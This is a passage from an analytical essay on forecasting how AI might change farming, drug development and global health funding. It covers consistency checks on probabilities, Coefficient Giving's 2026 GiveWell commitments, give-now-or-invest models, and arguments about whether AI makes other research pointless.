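Working backwards from a forecast is often the quickest way to test it. Suppose an advocate accepts the first row of the table and says there is a 75% chance that farming collapses by 2050. She must then put the chance of little change at 19% or less, even if she gives all the remaining probability to abrupt transformation, since 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9 is about 0.75. She may well believe that. But if she has also said that nobody can tell whether AI will change much by then, she has to give up one of the two claims.

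The same method is useful for Dickens's probabilities from the dispute about McDonald's. His 65% for a world with no physical humans and 15% for one with completely different food add up to an 80% chance that farming as we know it has ended by 2050, but most of that is the chance that there are no physical humans. In the 35% of cases where physical humans remain, completely different food has a 43% chance (15/35), the same as a world without AGI. A company deciding whether to develop meat substitutes should use the 43%, because it will have no customers in the other worlds.

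Sharp forecasts often apply to only one scenario. The table gives a 90% chance of collapse after an abrupt transformation, which a careless summary could turn into "AI will almost certainly end animal farming". Vaintrob and West are careful to limit their prediction to their central examples of a transformed world, in which they don't expect huge numbers of farmed animals. To turn such a conditional forecast into one for 2050, a reader has to multiply its probability by the chance that AI has transformed the world by then, and add the chance that farming ends without such a change.

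The way people define the scenario can also make the forecast circular. If a world that still has ordinary chicken farms wouldn't count as transformed, the forecast that transformation ends farming is true by definition and gives no information about chickens. It is safer to define the scenarios by what AI can do and how quickly the economy adopts it, and then forecast what happens to farms separately.

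People can also apply doubt selectively. A charity might tell donors not to fund cage-free campaigns because nobody can know whether there will be cages in 2050, then ask for money to write principles for AI systems that will protect hens in 2050. If its doubts about cages are strong enough to rule out the campaigns, they also count against its own project. The charity might answer, for example, that companies copy such principles from one generation of AI to the next. But then it needs evidence of that copying, and it should let the campaigners offer evidence that cage-free pledges last. Vaintrob and West mostly avoid this inconsistency, because they hold pledges and AI values to the same standard.

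### Coherent and wrong

Passing the averaging test proves very little about the world. Bertrand Russell opened his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind" by predicting that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have died out, civilisation would have fallen back into barbarism, or a single government would have unified the world (UnHerd, 2021). He was writing soon after a world war and during a nuclear arms race, and he saw world government as the only alternative to the other two outcomes (The Japan Times, 2016).

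Russell's forecast is coherent. The three outcomes exclude one another, so he could have divided 100% among them in any way without contradicting himself. But none of them happened. By 2000 there were nearly 200 governments, several with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear war had taken place. Russell had left out the possibility that the world might go on as it was for another fifty years, with rival armed states and no authority above them.

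UnHerd offers several explanations for the mistake, including divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism. Luck is another possibility. If the true chance of avoiding all three outcomes was one in ten, a forecaster who said so would have been reasonable but looked just as foolish in 2000. A single miss can't show that a probability was wrong, but it counts heavily against someone who left no room for the outcome that occurred. Russell allowed for it only in his phrase about the unforeseeable.

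*What we got wrong*, a European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) review of failed predictions, traces one kind of error to forecasters overestimating the issues and trends of their own day and extending them into the future. Orwell's *1984*, for instance, resembles the Soviet Union and the London of the 1940s much more than it resembles the 1980s. Russell made the same mistake with the arms race. Forecasts of farming written in 2026 could easily overestimate AI in the same way.

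In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a former British cabinet minister, predicted that by 2030 giant factories would make food directly from sunlight and farming would have all but vanished in "civilized" countries. That forecast will have failed in about four years. He reasoned that growing plants and feeding them to animals wastes most of the sun's energy, which is a good argument and one people still give for expecting meat substitutes to win. But it has been just as true every year since 1930, and farming has continued. Birkenhead had no way to build the factories, and AI might supply the missing knowledge, so his failure is a stronger warning about dates than about the direction of change. Vaintrob and West avoid giving a date by writing "at some point", which makes their forecast safer but much harder to plan with.

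A forecaster can leave room for a Russell-style surprise by adding a scenario for "something else", as the foundation did with its table of projects. If this scenario gets a probability of 10%, the probabilities of the others shrink to 90% of their former size. The outcome's probability under the new scenario could be anything from 0 to 1. The range for the collapse of farming then goes from 34–58% to 31–62%, and the range for farm jobs goes from 83–85% to 74–87%. The jobs range widens more in proportion because most of its precision came from assuming that the list of scenarios was complete, but it is still the narrower of the two.

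### Drug development: some stages change faster than others

Medicine is a useful second test because a drug has to pass through many stages, and AI is unlikely to speed them all up equally. Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, describes one possible world in which AI makes it dramatically faster to read scientific literature, find biological targets and design molecules. In that world, laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and the expansion of manufacturing capacity speed up much less.

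The arithmetic of such a world is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug takes twelve years from first idea to patients, four for the reading, searching and designing and eight for everything else. If AI makes the early work ten times as fast, it takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4. In general, if the share *f* of the time becomes *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

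With *f* at one third and *s* at 10, the whole process is 1.43 times as fast, and it would be only 1.5 times as fast if the early work took no time at all. However good the AI is at designing molecules, the total can't fall below eight years until somebody changes the later stages. This is more like the pinball table than the chess game. The forecaster needs to know only that patients in a two-year trial have to take the drug for two years, not which molecules the AI will propose or what it wants.

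The table applies the averaging test to three drug forecasts, with the same 20% to 60% range for little change and the same two-to-one split. The probabilities are again invented.

| Outcome by 2036 | Chance under little change | Under gradual transformation | Under abrupt transformation | Forecast if little change has 20% | Forecast if little change has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs promising molecules in a tenth of today's time | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 79% | 55% |
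| A new drug spends longer in testing and review than in design | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 93% | 91% |
| Most new drugs take under six years from idea to patients | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 19% | 11% |

Even if we can't predict AI, we can say with some confidence that testing and review will be the slow part. We can be much less sure how fast design will be, although AI affects design most directly. The figures in the last row differ by only about 9 percentage points, but the higher is almost twice the lower, so someone whose threshold for acting is a 15% chance would decide differently depending on which figure they used.

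If AI becomes able to design drugs quickly in 2029 and the later stages still take eight years, the first such drug would reach patients in 2037. By then, the tropical-disease foundation would have the results of its field study.

Still, the eight years depend on human rules as well as biology. Governments and companies took Covid-19 vaccines from the virus's genetic sequence to authorised use in under a year by running stages side by side and building factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If AI produced many good drugs and this created the same urgency, regulators might allow stages to overlap again. Overlapping them is easier for a pandemic vaccine, which can be tested quickly because many people are catching the disease, than for a drug whose benefits take years to appear. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that testing stays slow in an abrupt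 transformation, and lower it more for diseases where trials can produce results quickly.

Mousa also describes a "compressed 21st century", in which AI packs many decades of biological progress into a few years and leaves approval and distribution as the main obstacles. This is compatible with slow trials, because the number of drugs can rise without each one taking less time. Suppose the world can run 100 sets of trials at a time and one drug in ten succeeds. If AI picks better molecules and one in five succeeds, the same number of trials produces 20 new drugs instead of 10, but each still takes as long as before. A forecast that AI will double progress in medicine could therefore mean twice as many drugs or drugs in half the time, and only the first follows from better design.

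### Reading a field forecast

The questions below apply to any forecast of AI's effect on a particular field. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the claim that AI will halve drug development time, using the invented twelve-year figure.

| Question | For the claim about drugs |
|---|---|
| What exactly has to happen, and by when? | The clock could stop at approval or when patients get the drug. Without a date, the claim can never fail. |
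| Does the forecast assume a particular course for AI? | If it assumes that progress continues at full speed, multiply by the chance of that, then add the chance of halving the time without it. |
| How likely is the outcome if AI changes little? | If the answer is almost zero, the forecast can't be much higher than the chance that AI changes a lot. |
| Do the probabilities average to the stated figure? | With chances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 in the three scenarios, nobody can claim more than 50%. |
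| Why should the result be easier to predict than the steps? | Faster design isn't enough. Even if it took no time, the later stages would have to shrink from eight years to six. |
| What might be missing from the list of scenarios? | Regulators might accept simulated patients, or a scandal might make them demand longer trials. |
| Does the forecaster apply the same doubts to their own project? | A company that calls medicine in 2036 unforeseeable shouldn't promise investors a drug that year. |

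## Global health funding in 2026: spending faster and preparing for several AI futures

Coefficient Giving made two decisions in 2026 that depended partly on forecasts like these. On 23 July, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for cheap, well-tested ways to save and improve lives, such as vaccines, vitamin A and mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving made the commitment with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A month earlier, it had offered $10–30 million for work on what transformative AI would mean for global health.

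### What the funding bar measures

In July Coefficient Giving also halved its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it will accept from a grant, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), each dollar of a grant at 1,000x does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100, so the old bar was about $50 per healthy year. The tropical-disease foundation's invented figure of $1,000 per healthy year comes to 100x, a tenth of the new bar.

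GiveWell measures grants in multiples of a benchmark it originally based on giving cash to very poor households. Earlier in 2026, it lowered its threshold from 8 to 6. Coefficient Giving converts 1,000x on its own scale to roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, so a grant that just met GiveWell's new threshold scored about 1,330x. The weakest grants GiveWell would make were therefore doing about a third more good per dollar than the weakest Coefficient Giving would make. Moving money to GiveWell increases the total good done until the weakest grants at both organizations do equal good per dollar.

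The conversion is shaky, though. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that both organisations estimated the value of the same grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants, many of which support policy campaigns and research that may fail, were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave the two views equal weight. It also corrected the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health, and together the two changes made GiveWell's programmes look 44% better. Without them, a grant at GiveWell's threshold would have scored about 925x and missed the new bar. The case for sending the money to GiveWell therefore depended heavily on how far to trust estimates for policy work, a question unrelated to AI.

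### Why Coefficient Giving is spending faster

Coefficient Giving's most important reason for spending faster is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. Suppose donors would spend $100 million on a set of programmes this year and $300 million next year. An extra dollar would then do three times as much good this year as next, by 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb for diminishing returns. Moving $100 million from next year to this year would bring spending to $200 million in each, and an extra dollar would do equal good in either year.

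Charities also need time to hire people and set up in new regions before they can use several times as much money well. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the GiveWell commitment grew almost sixfold when the bar only halved. Halving the bar doubles the amount worth spending if returns are inversely proportional to spending, and quadruples it if returns fall only with the square root of spending. Coefficient Giving thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own, partly because health programmes are easier to expand than research or advocacy.

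Nobody knows how much of the expected money will arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the amount as the product of three very uncertain quantities: the value of some volatile assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that giving that goes to global health. With invented figures, $200 billion × 10% × 10% is $2 billion. If each quantity could be half or double its estimate, the total could range from $250 million to $16 billion.

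The second reason to spend faster is AI. If people manage transformative AI safely, Coefficient Giving expects it to make the world much richer and reduce the need for gifts later, so anyone with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner. Two of the organisation's leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different timelines for AI. They can still agree to spend faster, since a higher chance of transformative AI and an earlier date both favour doing so, but they may disagree about how much faster. The third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to speed up its giving, and Coefficient Giving defers to that wish more now that it expects extra money.

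AI is probably part of the first reason too. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the volatile assets, but some of its money clearly depends on AI companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, and they had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets, announced another link to AI companies in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

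The first two reasons could therefore fail together. If AI stalls, the expected donors may have much less to give, while poor people need help as much as before. The money spent quickly in 2026 would then be hard to replace.

In July Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. Four months later it promised another $3.5 billion, bringing the total since the start of 2026 to $4.5 billion (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Of the new money, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Reid's reasons are largely the same as in July.

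### Spend now or invest

The AI argument for spending early comes down to two numbers. Let *r* be the yearly return on invested money and *q* the yearly chance that a later gift stops being useful, because the recipients no longer need it or because AI has gone catastrophically wrong. Then

value of a dollar given after *t* years, compared with a dollar given now = [(1 + *r*) × (1 − *q*)]ᵗ

With a 5% annual return and a 10% annual chance (*q*) that the gift stops being useful, each year of waiting multiplies its expected value by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, which leaves about 75% after five years. At that return, waiting breaks even when *q* is about 4.8%.

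*q* may be lower than the yearly chance that AI transforms the world, because many people could stay poor in a transformed world. If half of the possible transformations would leave later gifts as useful as today's, *q* is half that yearly chance. Ord's forecast works out at a 5.6% yearly chance of transformation, which gives a *q* of 2.8%, and a dollar held for five years is then worth $1.11. Kokotajlo's 13% gives a *q* of 6.5%, and the dollar is worth 91 cents. If AI were the only consideration, two leaders with these timelines would disagree about whether to spend faster.

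In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who gives part of his income to charity, reasoned that if superintelligence goes horribly, he won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need his help that badly. Both outcomes are reasons to give to global health now.

Caleb Maresca replied that AI could also replace almost all human labour while raising the returns to capital. Billions of people might then have no work and no savings. The best argument for saving is that investments would grow fastest in some of the futures where people needed the money most, a possibility that a constant 5% return does not account for.

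The table splits the next five years into three futures. The numbers are invented.

| Future | Chance | What $1 grows to | Good per later dollar, compared with now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 50% | $1.28 | 1 | 1.28 |
| AI makes almost everyone rich | 25% | $4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI enriches investors but leaves many people poor | 25% | $4 | 1 | 4 |

The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 1.28 + 0.25 × 4, or 1.64, so the donor should invest, even with a one-in-four chance that nobody will need the money.

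But other donors would be richer in the third future too. If their gifts used up the best opportunities and an extra dollar did only a quarter as much good as today, waiting would be worth 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, and the donor should spend now. Waiting and spending now are equally good when a later dollar in that future does about 36% as much good as one today. Coefficient Giving's first reason matters here because donors whose fortunes come from AI would be giving at the same time. It is very hard to say whether they would give enough to cut the value of an extra dollar by two thirds, especially if the number of people in need has grown.

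Another argument for waiting is that later donors will know more. A donor who expects to lose a quarter of a gift's value by waiting five years would have to find projects that do a third more good to break even (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Such projects may well exist if AI changes which diseases matter most. Jackson Wagner, another commenter, agreed that priorities would be clearer once AI had begun to transform the economy, but said everyone else would have noticed by then. Tristan Cook thought money would most likely stop being useful after advanced AI arrives. Coefficient Giving prefers to act on today's information and adjust later. That policy is reasonable for grants that run for a year or two, although it can only redirect money that hasn't been spent.

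A toy model of AI safety spending suggests how much an earlier arrival date for AI might matter on its own. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* calculates the best yearly spending rate for money set aside for AI safety. With a median arrival date of about 2050, spending peaks at 3% of the money a year. With a median only ten years away, it rises to 5% a year for the first decade. This increase is modest, even though AI safety money, unlike global health money, has to achieve something before AI arrives. An earlier date alone therefore doesn't justify a sixfold increase in one year, but Coefficient Giving has other reasons for it.

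### GiveWell's discount rate and mosquito nets

GiveWell attributes its growth to a bigger and more experienced team, larger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower threshold, without mentioning AI. It also expects substantial new philanthropic money. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, from December 2025, its researchers answered questions about how to act while uncertain about what governments would stop funding. In an August 2026 podcast episode, GiveWell discussed AI as a tool for its own research.

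GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models allow for some upheaval. The 2022 essay *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* reports that GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered major changes to the world. It argues that transformative AI alone warranted more than 1.4 points, since a 50% chance of its arrival by 2040 is equivalent to a 3.8% chance each year.

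Deworming, whose main expected benefit is that treated children earn more as adults, was the programme most at risk. Its estimated value fell by 19% at a discount rate of 5% and by about 45% at 7%. Replacing GiveWell's 1.4 points with the 5.6% from Ord's forecast would bring the total discount rate to 8.2% and make the loss bigger.

The effect on GiveWell's programmes as a whole is smaller because the discount applies to future earnings and not to deaths averted. GiveWell didn't expect even a 10% rate to change its list of top charities. Commenters on the essay added that AI might take years to reach the poorest countries, which would justify a lower rate. They also thought saving a child's life could be worth more if AI lets people live longer and better.

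An insecticide-treated mosquito net lasts about three years, so a donor who buys one today only has to predict that children will still need protection from malaria until about 2029. A donor who funds a ten-year research programme has to predict that its results will still be useful in 2036, and for long enough afterwards to justify the cost. The table shows how much value each keeps if there is a constant yearly chance that it becomes useless, assuming the benefits are spread evenly over the years in which they occur.

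| Project | At 5.6% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nets that protect people for the next 3 years | 92% | 86% |
| A 10-year study whose results people then use for 10 years | 43% | 22% |

The higher rate lowers the value of the nets by 6 percentage points and halves the value of the study. Two donors with very different timelines could therefore both buy the nets but would probably disagree about whether to fund the study.

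A promise to buy nets later depends more on AI than a purchase today does. At the 10% rate, nets that reach villages in two years keep about 69% of their value (0.9² × 86%). That is still three times the share that the study keeps.

### The call for proposals and its four scenarios

Coefficient Giving also decided to pay people to think about a world in which those nets may no longer matter. Its *Request for Proposals* says that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on transformative AI. The top of the $10–30 million range is only 3% of the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations.

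*Funding Opportunity* (2026), Arizona State University's notice to researchers, emphasises that the call excludes projects that use AI as a tool to improve health. Such projects already receive other funding. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation is putting at least $1 billion over two years into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The foundation's chief executive said that efficiency gains could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

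Tools can also target the wrong problem. *AI for Health*, a review by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues that Coefficient Giving commissioned, looked at 258 organisations. It concluded that tools that save clinicians' time get more patients treated only where a shortage of that time limits care. Faster diagnosis doesn't help much if a clinic has run out of medicine.

The call applies the same idea to whole economies. It describes four ways AI could change the world, each with a different obstacle to better lives. Two are the medical futures that Mousa set out for drug development, and two are economic.

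| Scenario | Main obstacle | Work it would make urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of medical progress in a few years | Approving treatments and getting them to poor people | Patent and access rules for drugs that AI discovers; ways for donors to reward companies for developing drugs that poor countries need |
| AI speeds up some stages of research much more than others | Trials, regulation and manufacturing | Trial sites and stronger regulators in poorer countries; health data on populations that current data leave out |
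| Explosive economic growth | Sharing the gains | Design of a global institution to share them; plans for raising aid as wealth grows |
| Poor countries lose a usual route to growth | Lost jobs and tax revenue | Taxes that depend less on wages; tracking of jobs in outsourcing; other growth strategies |

In the last scenario, richer countries bring factories home and AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poorer countries sell abroad. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have many young people who will need jobs, and their governments could lose the tax revenue that pays for health care and welfare.

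This scenario also weakens the AI argument behind the $1 billion. In July, Coefficient Giving expected AI to reduce the need for gifts, but here the need grows, which is a reason to save some money for later. Both could happen, since the world as a whole can get richer while some countries get poorer. A funder who thinks this scenario is likely should give less weight to AI as a reason to spend quickly.

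The scenarios can overlap, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. For example, medicine might advance rapidly while Kenya's tax revenue falls. To apply the averaging test to a forecast about Kenyan hospitals, a researcher would first have to divide the scenarios into mutually exclusive combinations, including one in which none of them happens.

### People before prespecified projects

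Coefficient Giving doesn't expect itself or its applicants to find out which AI future will occur. It would rather support people working on important parts of the problem than pay for academic papers planned in advance. It is especially interested in new organisations and in people who have never worked on AI's future. Its examples include a policy fellow inside a government or think tank, and a one- or two-week gathering for doctoral students. Like the tropical-disease foundation's generalists, these people can switch topics if AI develops unexpectedly.

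The call also covers preparation, such as setting up regulators' offices or payment systems. Applicants who propose research have to show how it would lead to a decision, for example by informing a particular official. This requirement partly conflicts with the preference for open-ended work, because researchers who are freer to change subject can say less in advance about who will use their results. But it protects Coefficient Giving from funding years of interesting discussion that doesn't affect any decisions.

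Grants last up to two years by default, so most of them should produce results before the later AI dates. But some of the most useful preparations take longer. A country can't build a good drug regulator in two years, so an organisation that starts the work will need its grant renewed.

### Which preparations are useful in several futures

The table below gives a rough judgement of five steps from the call. It adds a future in which AI changes little, which the call's scenarios leave out but a funder still has to consider.

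| Step | Rapid medical progress | Uneven research | Explosive growth | Lost route to growth | AI changes little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and regulatory capacity in poorer countries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Digital identity and payment systems | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taxes that depend less on wages | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Access rules for drugs that AI discovers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
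| A global institution to share AI wealth | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |

Trial and regulatory capacity is the most robust of the five. Poorer countries need to test and approve medicines whether AI produces hundreds of new ones or chemists produce a few in the usual way. Payment systems are almost as robust, because a government can use them to share new wealth or help people who have lost their jobs.

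A less robust step can sometimes be the better one to fund. Cotton-Barratt's point about leverage applies here too. Even with only a 10% chance that the world will need an institution to share AI wealth, designing one is the better choice if the design, when needed, would do more than ten times as much good per dollar as a network of trial sites. Governments are also unlikely to pay for this kind of work until they need it. Coefficient Giving says it expects to make different bets for different outcomes, so it could fund both the design work and the trial sites.

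The call closed on 21 August, and Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have announced any grants under it by the end of November. It expected to take longer to review the larger applications, which are the most likely to build trial sites or regulators.

The tropical-disease foundation can use the idea without waiting for the results. Its ten-year field study needs staff in several hundred villages, a way of asking patients for consent, and reliable health records. With a little more money, the foundation could set these up so that other researchers could run trials there too. On Kokotajlo's dates, the field study's results have an expected value of 24 units, compared with 40 for the policy study. If this trial network were worth another 20 units however AI develops, the field study would total 44 and rank above the policy study.

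## The claim that AI makes research on other problems pointless

So far the tropical-disease foundation has only had to choose how to work on its disease. Some people would tell it to drop the disease altogether, arguing that AI will soon make work on other problems useless. The Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, examined this claim in 2025. Its members had often heard it at a conference from people who were starting to doubt their own projects, and some potential funders had similar doubts.

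The team mostly accepted that AI's effects will come soon, be enormous and reach every field, but disputed that this makes other work nearly worthless. It argued only about whether AI undercuts other projects, which means removing most of their value. It did not address whether AI work outweighs them, which means that they keep their value but the same money would do more good if spent on AI. If AI ends malaria next year, it undercuts a charity that hands out mosquito nets. If the nets go on saving lives but AI safety research would save more for the same money, AI work outweighs the nets.

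### Three arguments for dropping other work

The argument the team heard most often is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will solve our other problems. Even if it does so in five years, a project that helps people until then will have done five years of good. The team also asked how AI would solve these problems. A new invention may need hardware, energy and data that nobody has yet, and it has to work with older systems. If a law blocks a solution, an AI that obeys human laws can't get around it, so somebody still has to campaign to change the law. Aligned AI also wouldn't necessarily end factory farming. Most people buy its products, and an AI that gives people what they already choose might make the farms bigger and cheaper to run.

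A more pessimistic argument is that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, may kill everyone, so nothing else matters until that danger has passed. The team replied that a nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people think everybody should work on preventing one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to spend more on reducing the risk from AI than the risk from nuclear weapons, but a 10% chance of catastrophe removes at most about 10% of the expected value of research on malaria. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should discount that research far more, so the strength of the argument depends on the forecast. Some catastrophes would also leave people alive, for instance under a permanent dictatorship, and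 work on other problems might then matter more than it does now.

The remaining argument is that AI will change so much that people should save their resources and make new plans afterwards.

The team thought all three arguments had the same structure:

1. The value of the future depends on how the AI transition goes, and work on other problems has no significant separate effect on it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
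3. The only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI.

Therefore, the only effective thing to do is to work directly on AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. The team admitted that this version is stronger than what many people believe, and that "effective" is vague.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| AI may arrive as many separate changes, spread over decades and different in each place | 1 |
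| New drugs and foods still need factories, laws and willing buyers | 1 |
| Projects can do good before AI changes much | 2 |
| Work on AI may fail, go out of date or do harm | 3 |
| Work on other problems can help the AI transition go well | 3 |

The objections to premise 1 depend heavily on timing. The team's example was research on health systems in a poor country, which is probably useless if AI transforms those systems next year but may be extremely valuable if that takes twenty years. The team also cited Russell's failed prediction about the nuclear age. Ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered after 1945, even though nuclear weapons changed both.

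The last objection is easy to overrate. Systems for detecting new diseases, and the international cooperation behind them, could be useful in an AI crisis, and research on what animals feel could reach AI systems through their training data. These examples show that "only" in premise 3 is wrong, but they don't show that disease surveillance is a good way to make AI safe, and the team didn't claim that it was. A funder who cares mainly about AI would usually do better to fund AI work.

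### Which problems AI might solve

The team asks how likely AI is to achieve each project's goal without the project, rather than dropping whole causes. Success may require scientific, economic, political and cultural progress, and the team is most confident that AI will help with the science. But science may not be enough. HIV drugs, for example, work extremely well, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and staff that delivered them. The team cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

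The table applies the framework to two of the team's examples, with some details added.

| Question | New malaria drugs | An end to factory farming |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific progress | AI will probably help a lot in finding drugs | AI will probably help a lot in making substitutes for meat |
| Economic progress | AI may cut costs, but someone must pay for trials and delivery | AI may cut the cost of substitutes, and of meat too |
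| Political progress | Regulators must approve the drugs and governments must keep clinics open | Laws must allow substitutes and stop protecting farms |
| Cultural progress | Patients must trust the drugs, usually a smaller obstacle | Buyers must accept the substitutes |
| Do opponents gain from AI? | Hardly, since no industry profits from malaria | Yes, meat companies can use it to cut costs and to lobby |
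| Payoff date | One or two years for delivering existing drugs, ten or more for finding new ones | A few years for better cages, perhaps decades for a change in public values |

AI is less likely to complete a project alone if the project needs several kinds of progress. Suppose it needs four, and AI has an 80% chance of achieving each. If the chances are independent, the probability of achieving all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the four always succeed or fail together, it is 80%. The actual probability is probably in between, because most of these kinds of progress are easier for a rich and well-governed country.

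For malaria, this suggests that AI could reduce the value of searching for new molecules more than the value of studying how to deliver drugs. Research on keeping clinics supplied could even become more valuable, since AI may lead to more drugs for them to hand out.

In its farming example, the team wrote that building plants to make meat from cells would take years. A commenter replied that AI might let companies skip most of the usual trial and error, that investors would be much richer, and that companies could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The team agreed that construction was a weak part of its case, but still doubted that people would want the new products and that the law would let companies sell them. However, it also thought very cheap substitutes could change a culture quite quickly, so the cultural obstacle partly depends on the economic one.

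AI is generally less likely to make a project pointless if the project produces benefits soon, but some slow projects are safe too. For example, if a movement to protect animals influences how people build and use AI, the transition to transformative AI could multiply the movement's effect, even if most of the benefit comes fifty years from now.

### Leaving research to later AI

Research looks easier for AI to replace than campaigning. If in five years an AI system could do a four-year study better and in a week, starting the study today may seem foolish.

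*Which questions can't we punt* makes the fullest case for leaving research to later AI ("punt" here means postpone). It is about AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. The essay's guess is that the world's capacity for such research will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It therefore argues that today's researchers should concentrate on what people need to know before then, such as which AI abilities will come first and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They should mostly postpone questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies or what laws should govern superintelligent agents. The essay still recommends a little work on postponed questions, in case the extra capacity doesn't come in time.

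Ord replied in a comment that this last possibility deserves much more weight. Let *p* be the chance that AI does 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, then

share of its value that today's work keeps = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 100

Work done today keeps about half its value if *p* is 50% and about 11% if *p* is 90%. Ord thought 90% was hard to reach. Since a researcher's best project can easily be worth more than twice the alternative, he concluded that later AI work is an important factor in choosing a topic but "isn't a filter".

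A field can use the same assumption to decide how to divide its researchers. Suppose twelve researchers can work on two equally important questions, and later AI has a 50% chance of making today's work on one of them unnecessary. Under Ord's rule, that question should get half as much work as the other, so four researchers should study it and eight should study the other. If the chance were 90%, it should get a tenth as much, or about one researcher.

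Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying for the essay, accepted the arithmetic but had two doubts. First, he thought a researcher who works on a postponable question is preparing for futures without AI help, and should ask how much difference the work would make in those futures. If *p* is 90% and the work would do three times as much good in such a future as Ord's calculation assumes, it keeps about 30% of its value instead of 11%. Cotton-Barratt didn't know whether the work would do more good or less. Second, he noted that people might be able to make timely AI help more likely, which could be better than doing the research themselves.

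His other doubt was about the 90% limit. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would be far better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. Ord agreed that a few questions might pass 90%, but he warned that outside researchers might not get access to the best systems, that AI might become excellent at engineering well before it was good at philosophy, and that people might need an answer earlier than expected because new ideas take time to spread. Ord's argument is stronger for most topics, since anyone who confidently forecasts that AI will help has to rule out all of these problems.

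Research on AI strategy is also unusually well suited to postponing because it consists almost entirely of thinking, whereas a study of a tropical disease needs patients and several rainy seasons. The disease study also starts to help as soon as its results are available, which Ord's formula leaves out. Suppose an answer is worth 10 units for every year that the health ministry has it over the next twenty years, and AI might supply the same answer at the end of year five.

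| Study started now | Value if AI certainly supplies the answer | Value if there is a 70% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 year | 40 | 85 |
| Takes 4 years | 10 | 55 |
| Takes 10 years | 0 | 30 |

If AI supplies the answer, the one-year study still gives it to the ministry four years earlier, which is worth 40 units. If AI doesn't, the study gives the ministry nineteen years of use, worth 190 units. The expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 190, or 85 units, and about two thirds of that comes from cases where AI never supplies the answer. All of the ten-year study's value comes from those cases. The foundation could reduce its losses by stopping the ten-year study once AI had answered the question.

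Four kinds of research are worth doing now even if AI will be much better at research later. The clearest is research that someone needs for a decision they will make before then. If the ministry will sign a ten-year contract for medicines in 2028, an excellent study in 2031 will be too late to improve the contract.

Other research needs data that only people can collect for now. The team's example is a survey of how many farmed chickens have sore, inflamed feet. Floor sensors might do this one day, but sending a person is currently cheaper. The team expects AI to take over such work eventually, but records of present conditions are harder to replace because no later system can go back and examine villagers in 2027. The foundation could therefore collect the data now and leave much of the analysis to AI.

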